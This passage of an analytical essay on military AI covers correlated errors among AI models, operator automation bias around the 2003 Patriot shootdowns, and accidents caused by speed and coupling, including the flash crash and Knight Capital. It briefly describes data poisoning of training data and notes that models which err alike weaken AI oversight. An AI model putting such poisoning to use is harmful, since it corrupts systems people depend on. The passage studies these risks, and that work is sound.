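In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

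Random choice is a low baseline for how often models would pick the same wrong answer, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often because it was attractive. People might pick it too. But if every unit in a fleet is drawn to the same mistake, the result is as bad as if they shared a defect, and an enemy who builds decoys is trying to cause this.

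The better models were more alike in their errors. To measure this fairly, researchers have to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. One measure is

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82 percent of questions (81 percent both right and 1 percent both wrong). If they actually agree on 91 percent, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model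 with others in its group from different developers. The models' mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the study did not establish its cause.

A more accurate model fails less often, so an army will usually want it, but its remaining failures are more likely to affect a competing supplier's model as well.

These two studies used models that are now old, but newer ones also fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 percent. To see whether the correlations between pairs could have predicted this, Chen used a standard model of shared error, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) writes as

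*Z* = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) *ξ*

Each model has its own *Z* for a question and answers wrongly if *Z* falls below a threshold. *Z* combines *U*, a random influence common to all the models, with *ξ*, a random influence on one model alone, and ρ sets how much *U* counts. Fitted to the observed pairs, this formula predicted that all the models would be wrong on 2.1 percent of problems. The actual rate was about two and a half times as high. That ratio rests on only seventeen problems, and Chen puts it anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once.

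Voting among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. A commander who took agreement among several models as confirmation would therefore have much less evidence than it seemed.

Averaging many estimates improves accuracy less when their errors are correlated. By the variance formula, the average of *n* estimates whose errors correlate at *r* is about as accurate as the average of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities, and found that errors correlated at 0.591 between different models and at 0.906 between repeated answers from one model.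 At these correlations, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones if they come from different models and about 1.1 if they come from the same model.

These measurements all come from language models, mostly on questions with fixed answers, so they may not carry over to target recognition. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies disagreed with one another, which suggests that separate training gives image classifiers some diversity, but a fleet of those copies would still have done badly in the same bad weather.

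### Shared data, base models and suppliers

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and pictures, so a gap in that material can affect all their models. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes data poisoning, a hostile version of this problem in which someone manipulates training data so that a system learns the wrong thing. If several suppliers use the same poisoned data, buying from all of them gives little protection.

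Many developers also start from an existing base model and train it further. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised the rate of identical errors by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. An army that buys from two contractors to avoid common failures would need to ask what each one built on and, whatever they answer, test whether the models make the same errors.

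Using models from different suppliers may reduce shared failures only a little. In one of Chen's tests with 15 models, errors correlated at 0.53 on average between models from the same provider and at 0.46 between models from different providers. One altered picture can also fool several companies' models, so an enemy may need only one trick against a mixed fleet, although the trick is less certain to work on every drone than if they all shared one model.

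Armed forces also have practical reasons to use fewer systems. When Maven replaces several older systems, staff have fewer programs to learn, but any error in Maven reaches all of them, and they no longer have a second system to compare it with.

### Repairing a fleet, and crews who think alike

A large advantage of a shared model is that a single correction can repair every copy. Scharre points out that even a fully autonomous weapon can be corrected before its next mission. If 100 drones use ten different models, engineers may have to find and fix ten different faults, each of which appears on fewer missions and so takes longer to notice. Manufacturers have to repair a fleet of faulty engines one by one, but a software correction can reach a whole fleet as fast as its communications allow.

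Correcting the shared model helps only if the first failure is small enough to survive. If a decoy fools three drones out of 100, a corrected model may protect the other 97 within a week, but the correction comes too late if the decoy fools all 100 in the first hour of a war. The corrected model can also have a new fault, which every drone will share if they are all updated at once.

Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because they are idiosyncratic, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The evidence on forecasting supports him. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average when the models predicted the answers to 568 questions, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

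But military training is designed to make people act alike. SAC's bomber crews all reacted the same way to the false warning of June 1980 because they followed the same instructions. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes in geometry without being trained to agree. People whose errors have a low correlation are also not fully independent. At an *r* of 0.2, the average of 100 people's estimates is worth that of about five independent ones, compared with 1.3 at an *r* of 0.77. If a company of soldiers all learned to recognise vehicles from the same silhouettes, their errors would probably be more correlated than those of a crowd of forecasters and less correlated than those of copies of one model, but none of these studies measured such a company.

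## Why operators form wrong expectations of the system

According to Scharre, an operator can control an autonomous system only if they can predict its behaviour and correct it when it fails. Correction depends largely on having enough time, while prediction depends on the operator's mental model, a working idea of what the system does, when it fails and what it will do next.

Operators can have a good mental model of a system without knowing how it works inside. Most drivers couldn't explain their brakes, but they know that the car will take longer to stop on ice. Scharre also says that complex systems may behave predictably in most conditions, so it is a misunderstanding to call them simply unpredictable. Operators are unsure mainly about where those conditions end.

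### How a mental model forms

People learn what to expect from a machine from training, from watching it work, and from comparing it with things they already know, especially other people. All three methods work badly for a machine learning system.

Instructors can teach operators only what somebody already knows about a system. On an older system, they can teach a rule, such as that the computer treats anything fast, descending and silent as a missile. The makers of a learned system can't name most of its failure conditions, so instructors have only an accuracy figure and perhaps a short list of known weaknesses to pass on.

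Operators learn little from watching a system whose serious errors are rare. Suppose a classifier is wrong once in a thousand cases and an operator handles 300 cases a year. The chance that the operator sees no error in the first year is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. This assumes that operators find out about every error, which is optimistic in a war, where people may never check what a missile hit.

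Operators who expect an AI system to fail the way people do will be wrong, because it makes different kinds of errors. Scharre describes a test of image classifiers that generally identified objects about as well as people do. The classifiers identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in pictures that look to a person like static or wavy lines. An operator who has worked with human analysts expects mistakes about distant or half-hidden vehicles, but has no reason to expect mistakes like these. Language models probably make the comparison with people more tempting because they write fluent, specific paragraphs, and a staff officer who writes such a paragraph has usually looked into the matter.

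Operators can also misunderstand conventional automation. In 2009, Air France Flight 447's airspeed sensors froze while it was crossing the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. Within 11 seconds they had identified the loss of airspeed readings, and the aircraft was flying normally. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre blames the crash partly on opaque automation and a poor interface. He also cites it as a case of trusting automation too little, but this fits his own account badly, because the autopilot was already off and the pilots' problem was that they kept misreading what the aircraft was doing.

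### The Tornado

The best-documented military cases are the two aircraft that American Patriot batteries shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one over Kuwait and the other over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classifies what its radar tracks and, as MIT Technology Review describes, shows the results as icons on a screen. The system needs a person's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The Army had sent the batteries to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no general air defence role.

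The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account of the first case. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. Its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the Tornado an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

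The airmen's mental model was also wrong, because they thought their identification equipment worked. The navigator had checked its switches, but the power supply had probably failed in a way that the cockpit did not display. There was a procedure for returning without the equipment, but the crew didn't know they needed to use it.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. British investigators thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. They also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

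The accident's three failures, in the classification, the identification signal and the human check, were linked, although Scharre treats them as independent. The computer used the lack of a reply to the encrypted signal as one sign of a missile, and the Ministry of Defence found that a reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then relied on that classification, so a single electrical fault in the Tornado weakened all three safeguards.

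The crew had about a minute, according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than ten seconds, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The US investigation found no negligence and found that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

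### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track on 2 April, and that the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

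He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. When the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that "ready" now meant "fire" or forgot it under pressure. Either way, the officer had the wrong mental model of the system. The safety measure contributed to the error because it had turned an order that sounded like preparation into an order to shoot.

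US Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), its summary stated that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the command centre had ordered two launches. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident". In this version, the operators mistakenly treated agreement as confirmation, although the two batteries were the same kind of system observing the same aircraft. The summary did not explain why they took an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley explains more, but his account of how the interceptor found the F/A-18 is a reconstruction, and Scharre, who corresponded with him, still listed the reason as unknown.

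An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system that the Army built to defend against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft are common, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed with the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, despite a clock error that had let one Scud through.

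Over the next 12 years, the Army trained Patriot's control officers mainly on ballistic missiles. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills the officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". It also cut crews' training and put less experienced people in important positions. Hawley quotes the Army's investigators on the resulting culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users believed the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

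Operational tests had already revealed the misclassifications. By Hawley's account, the developers never fully fixed them, and information about them did not reach crew training or operating procedures. The failure to pass it on is the most damning finding, because crews could easily have been warned that the system might classify a friendly aircraft descending towards them with a failed identification unit as an anti-radiation missile.

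Crews had some basis for trusting the Patriot system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. A crew that drew on this record would have been right to trust the system against ballistic missiles, but the record did not show whether the system could tell a Tornado from an anti-radiation missile.

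Some people expected trouble from the Patriot. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, says in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles, and wondered what was real. In his last e-mail home, White named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

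According to Riggs, at least some crews had seen the system fail, which complicates the view that crews trusted it blindly because they never had. But knowing that some tracks are false doesn't help much if they look like real ones, and the crews' training had not covered how to recognise false alarms.

Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper that the Army ignored, and he later worked on the Army's study of the human errors. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board made much the same criticism of how the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

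These cases show that operators can be badly wrong about a system whose makers understand it. They do not show that opacity caused the wrong expectations, because engineers had written Patriot's classification criteria and could have explained them to the crews. With a learned classifier, even a conscientious army might be unable to write the warning that Patriot crews should have received.

### When it makes sense to follow the machine

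Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Following a good machine is often sensible, so the bias is not simply laziness. Suppose a classifier and an operator each judge 1,000 objects as hostile or friendly. The classifier is wrong on 10, the operator is wrong on 100, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 108 objects, and the classifier will be right on 99 of those.

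An operator who always defers to the classifier makes 10 errors, far fewer than the 100 he would make alone. If he could pick out the nine disagreements in which he is right, he would make only one error, on the object they both misjudge. To do that, he has to know what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes. Without that knowledge, he is probably wrong each time he overrules it, and he will learn to stop. An army that keeps him at the console to catch rare errors then has hardly any check on the classifier. Hawley makes a similar point about training when he calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

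General knowledge about AI may not prevent wrong expectations of a system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security identification task, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to trained crews. But it suggests that short introductory courses could move soldiers from distrust to overconfidence.

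The evidence that explanations from the AI correct operators' expectations is disappointing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people solve problems with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The help improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Perhaps people mostly treat an explanation as a sign of competence, as they might a colleague's confident manner. The tasks were civilian and the models are now old, so newer explanations might do better. But an army would have to show that explanations lead its operators to reject more wrong answers, not merely that operators like them.

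### Updates that break what operators know

An operator who learns a model's weaknesses has learned its error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that people's mental models, and the performance of the human-AI team, depended on how simply this boundary could be described and how consistently the model erred within it. An operator can easily remember that a model fails on vehicles under netting, but a learned classifier's error boundary may well depend on some combination of shadow, camera angle and compression, which is hard to remember.

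Retraining can change which cases a system gets wrong, so what operators have learned about its errors may no longer hold. Bansal's group tested this effect in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). People made 150 decisions with a classifier's advice, and halfway through, the researchers replaced the classifier, which was right 80 percent of the time, with one that was right 85 percent of the time. Team performance improved if the new classifier's errors were compatible with what people had learned. If it made errors where the old one had been right, performance got worse despite the classifier's higher accuracy, then settled once people had time to adjust.

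In an invented, extreme example, an operator has learned exactly which 800 of 1,000 kinds of case the old model gets right. He follows the model on those and judges the other 200 himself, slowly but correctly.

| | Old model | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's correct answers | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| Correct on the 800 he trusts | 800 | 800 | 650 |
| Correct on the other 200 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
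| Team's correct answers, before he adjusts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |

Both updates make the model equally accurate, but the incompatible one puts 150 errors exactly where the operator has stopped looking.

Engineers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new mistakes:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right

A larger λ protects more of what operators know, but usually reduces accuracy. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training on more data alone could give surprisingly low compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve the trade-off by fitting the penalty to each user. The best method for each user improved it by 12.7 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so some users gained a lot and others hardly anything. Personalized versions would also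 be awkward for a Patriot crew, whose members share one system and change shifts and postings.

### Opaque colleagues and animals

Opacity alone does not prevent people from forming good expectations. People predict each other fairly well without seeing inside one another's heads, and a soldier may trust a dog to find explosives without knowing how it tells one smell from another.

Handlers and dogs train together for a long time on samples that trainers have hidden, so the handler soon learns of each miss. The dog's task is narrow. A tired or distracted dog usually looks tired or distracted, and nobody secretly replaces it overnight with a dog that has different weaknesses. Human colleagues can also admit that they are unsure, and they often make mistakes similar to those their coworkers might make.

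An army can help crews learn what to expect from a learned system by keeping its task narrow, hiding known targets among the real pictures, and leaving a version unchanged long enough for crews to get to know it. Visible signs of trouble are harder to provide. An experimental Air Force targeting program reported 90 percent confidence when it was correct about 25 percent of the time, so its reported confidence gave no warning that it was failing.

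A partner's label also affects how people work with it. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that had an "AI" member secretly controlled by a human expert. The all-human teams did significantly better overall, though not on easy tasks, and gained more from experience. The "AI" was a skilled person, so the limits of AI can't explain the difference. The other members may have coordinated less well with it because they thought it was a machine. The hidden expert may also have behaved differently from an ordinary teammate, but the result still suggests that some poor teamwork comes from expectations people have before the system does anything.

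An operator can sometimes catch an error without a good model of the machine. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had in fact caused a false alarm. Petrov didn't need to predict that fault, because he knew what a real attack ought to look like. The crew that shot down the Tornado had much less outside information, because their communications equipment was still in transit. Giving operators information from outside the system may therefore be more useful than teaching them a great deal about how it works.

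### What would give operators better expectations

A reliable confidence figure would help the operator most directly. A missile icon by itself doesn't show whether a track fits the missile criteria easily or only just. If answers marked "70 percent" were right seven times in ten, an operator could check those first without knowing why the system was unsure. But such figures are least reliable in new conditions, where the operator's own expectations are also worst. A figure that was accurate throughout peacetime could even make the operator more trusting on the first day of a war.

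Operators seldom see the system make errors, but they can practise on failures in training. Hawley wants crews to train on "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system, instead of the drills that dominated Patriot training before 2003. The Defense Science Board likewise asked for confusing scenarios with surprises that crews had not been briefed on. Engineers could collect the errors that a learned system makes in testing and show an operator more of them in a week than he would otherwise see in years. He might then learn to recognise their pattern, if they have one.

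Patriot's later record is discouraging. The Army added the 2003 incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. In a 2006 operational test of new software, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them far too often. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. This record is a weak test of training on known errors, because the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and its personnel rules still moved people on before they became truly proficient. But the failures in unscripted events are worrying, because such training can prepare a crew only for errors similar to the known ones.

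Too much practice on failures could also teach crews to distrust a system that is usually right. Hawley warns that operators who interfere too much during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed. Trainers would have to include enough cases where the system is right for crews to learn when to leave it alone, and tell crews how often it actually fails.

Keeping versions stable preserves what crews have learned, but it conflicts with the need to retrain when conditions change. The models that the Americans retrained overnight on Russian tanks in 2022 had been of little use before that, so it would have made no sense to keep them unchanged for the analysts' sake. An army could instead release updates at set times, test each one for new errors on cases that the old version handled correctly, and show crews examples of those errors before they use it. Even a frozen model behaves consistently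 only on the same kind of pictures. When the enemy changes its camouflage, the model gets more targets wrong, and the crew's experience becomes out of date even though the software hasn't changed.

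## How speed and coupling turn an error into an accident

An operator who notices a failure can limit the harm only if there is still time to act. Two weapons with the same error rate can therefore differ enormously in what Scharre calls damage potential.

### From one wrong target to many

Damage potential depends first on how hazardous the task is. In Scharre's examples, a weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. The total harm also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to notice the failure and stop it.

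How quickly an error can be corrected depends largely on the type of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person's approval before each engagement, which is known as having a human "in the loop". A supervised weapon carries on unless a person stops it. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can see a failure and intervene in time. Jamming can make a supervised weapon fully autonomous in the middle of a mission if its designers let it keep firing without a radio link.

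If a fault persists, the number of wrong attacks is roughly the smaller of two numbers:

*m* and 1 + *T*/*t*

Here *m* is the number of missiles on board, *T* is the time from the first wrong attack to the correction, and *t* is the time between attacks, with *T*/*t* rounded down.

Suppose three drones each carry 12 missiles and share a fault that makes them mistake friendly lorries for enemy ones on one mission in 1,000. There are plenty of lorries in range. The first drone's operator approves one wrong target, sees the result and refuses the next request. The second drone's operator needs 90 seconds to realise what is happening and stop it. Nobody can recall the third drone. The table gives the number of wrong attacks on a mission where the fault appears.

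| | One attack every 5 minutes | One every 20 seconds | One every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supervised | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Cannot be recalled | 12 | 12 | 12 |

All three drones would score the same on a test that measured only how often the fault appears. Supervision works as well as approval if the drone attacks slowly, but makes no difference if it attacks fast. In practice, the first drone could not attack every two seconds, because it has to wait for its operator. That delay protects the lorries, but it also slows attacks on real targets.

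The example depends on the fault lasting. If each error were isolated, stopping after the first would prevent hardly any others, and the approving operator would help only by spotting the error beforehand. Errors from distribution shift tend to last because the snow or the new netting is still there when the system picks its next target. They can also affect every identical drone in the area, which multiplies the damage.

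### A person as slack

A person who must approve each attack provides slack in Perrow's sense, because the weapon can't attack until the person decides, and the person can often choose an alternative. Scharre compares this person to a circuit breaker, since a failure in one engagement no longer leads automatically to another. He doesn't expect the person to prevent every first failure. People were at the controls for both Patriot shootdowns in 2003, but he thinks they prevented mass fratricide by quickly regaining control.

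A few seconds can be enough for a person to stop an error from becoming an accident. Scharre quotes an account of an American air attack on a Serbian radar in April 1999, in which an officer steered the weapon using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he decided to steer the weapon into an empty field. He had only one weapon to watch, could judge the target by looking at the picture, and had somewhere harmless to send the weapon.

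Diagnosing a failure usually takes much longer. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and ground control still needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange readings. An operator doesn't need a diagnosis if the weapon can be safely switched off, but an air defence battery that stops firing during a missile attack leaves everyone near it exposed. Its crew has to decide whether the system is failing before stopping it, and may have only seconds.

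### When the slack is only nominal

Letting a person override a system doesn't guarantee slack. Scharre imagines an inattentive passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, and calls this "merely the illusion of control". He also notes that by 2016, a person added nothing to a computer's play in chess games with 30 to 60 seconds per move, and could make it worse.

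Too many recommendations have the same effect as too little time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that people asked to approve a thousand targets in a day are "rubber-stamping", whereas Petrov had one alarm to assess and time to doubt it. One person reviewing all thousand targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work would have about seven minutes per target, so the total alone, like Maven's target rate, is a poor guide to the quality of review.

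Automation bias can also make approval a habit for people who work with a machine that is usually right. Habitual approval offers little protection, particularly if the reviewer never learns what the weapon hit. In the drone example, the first operator stopped after one wrong attack because he saw the result. If he had received no reports and rejected only one wrong target in ten, he would have approved about 11 of 12 wrong recommendations, and the drone would have done nearly as much damage as one that nobody can recall.

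### The dispute over targeting speed

Congress heard this argument on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among growing concerns. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. If they are right, a rule that only requires a person to approve each strike does not guarantee any slack.

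The five listed witnesses came from two human rights groups, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, so none represented the Pentagon. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials that putting AI adoption ahead of governance may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

Defense officials had argued for speed in the spring. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more specific reason on 19 May. He said a planned interceptor in space would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic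 missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile separated into decoys and several munitions. Michael also agreed that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, "absolutely needs updating".

Supervised weapons already do a similar job closer to the ground. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with air, rocket or missile defences that could fire without waiting for approval, because an enemy can launch more missiles at once than people can handle individually. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper that warns about trained systems in unfamiliar conditions, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

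That case is strongest when the target limits the time for a decision. An incoming missile does, and a mobile launcher about to drive off may too. A building usually doesn't, so another ten minutes of checking does little harm. Scharre makes a similar point about attackers on foot, who move so slowly that the time needed to authorise each shot hardly matters. The officials and the critics are therefore partly talking about different engagements. An army could let its missile defences fire automatically and still require a slow review of planned strikes.

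Competition makes that line hard to maintain. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre describes a security dilemma in which one state's faster systems make its rivals less secure and push them to automate too. All of them may end up with less control and no lasting advantage. He quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if an enemy's machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

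Rushing to field weapons can also reduce the slack before anyone uses them. Scharre recounts that schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 aircraft to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

### When opposing systems meet

An army can test its software against a simulated enemy, but it doesn't have the enemy's actual software. Neither side will share its software, since an opponent who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it. The first full test of the two systems together may take place in a crisis.

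Suppose two countries use software to decide how many drones to send to a disputed border, and each program sends 10 percent more than it detects on the other side. Each rule looks moderate, and in tests against a fixed number of enemy drones, its output stabilizes at once. But when the two programs respond to each other, the numbers grow by 10 percent at every step. Ten drones become about 108 after 25 steps, though neither program has a fault. The two governments have about a day to notice and telephone each other if each step takes an hour, but only 25 seconds if each step takes a second.

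Real systems would have limits on their numbers, and an army could test for this particular loop if it thought of it, so the problem is the loops that nobody has thought of. Scharre adds that a fully autonomous drone on patrol before a war could start the fighting by attacking a target that would be legitimate in wartime.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz considers how such speed might affect nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours might allow local commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on warning alone. People under time pressure also rely more on quick, intuitive judgement. But he gives reasons to doubt that states would accept such risks. Militaries want systems that work, leaders dislike limiting their own options, and a state confident that it could retaliate after a first strike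 has less need to hurry. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the question.

### Two accidents on the stock market

Competing programs in financial markets have interacted faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two federal market regulators.

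Traders were already nervous about European debt when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by a CFTC commissioner (Chilton, 2010). According to the report's text in Mother Jones (2010), the program set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price and time.

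High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. When other buyers ran short, these traders began reselling the contracts to one another, which increased the trading volume. The selling program responded to rising volume by offering more contracts, according to CNNMoney (2010), although much of that volume now came from traders who didn't want to keep them. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

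The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall to ordinary shares, and the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". Others have disputed the official account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. If he did contribute, the crash resembles war even more closely, because an opponent was deliberately exploiting other traders' programs.

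The other accident, at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, required only the firm's own software. A faulty software installation triggered a defect in the router that sent Knight's orders to the market. The router no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. According to an SEC order, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

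Knight missed several chances to limit the damage. Internal emails mentioned an error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. NORAD had lacked the same kind of check in June 1980. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight's risk-monitoring tool could not stop orders automatically, so the router kept trading while staff looked for the fault.

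The losses exceeded $460 million and brought Knight close to bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). They averaged about $10 million a minute. If they had built up evenly, stopping the router after one minute would have prevented almost 98 percent of them. The same defect would have been a minor problem in a system that sent one order an hour.

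Markets have protections that armies facing each other lack. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators introduced more circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too fast. Scharre reports that more than 1,000 were triggered on one day in August 2015. A halt works because it stops everyone at once, whereas an army that pauses alone may give its enemy an opening. Regulators can also investigate all the firms involved and impose new rules on them. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the CFTC and SEC published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. Two states at war have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any common halt themselves.

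In another respect, markets are more tightly coupled than most battlefields. A drone needs minutes to reach a target and eventually runs out of missiles, while a trading program can send thousands of orders a second for as long as someone accepts them. Software for cyber operations has fewer of these physical limits, so the trading accidents are probably a better guide to how it could fail than to how drones could.

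### Automation that buys time

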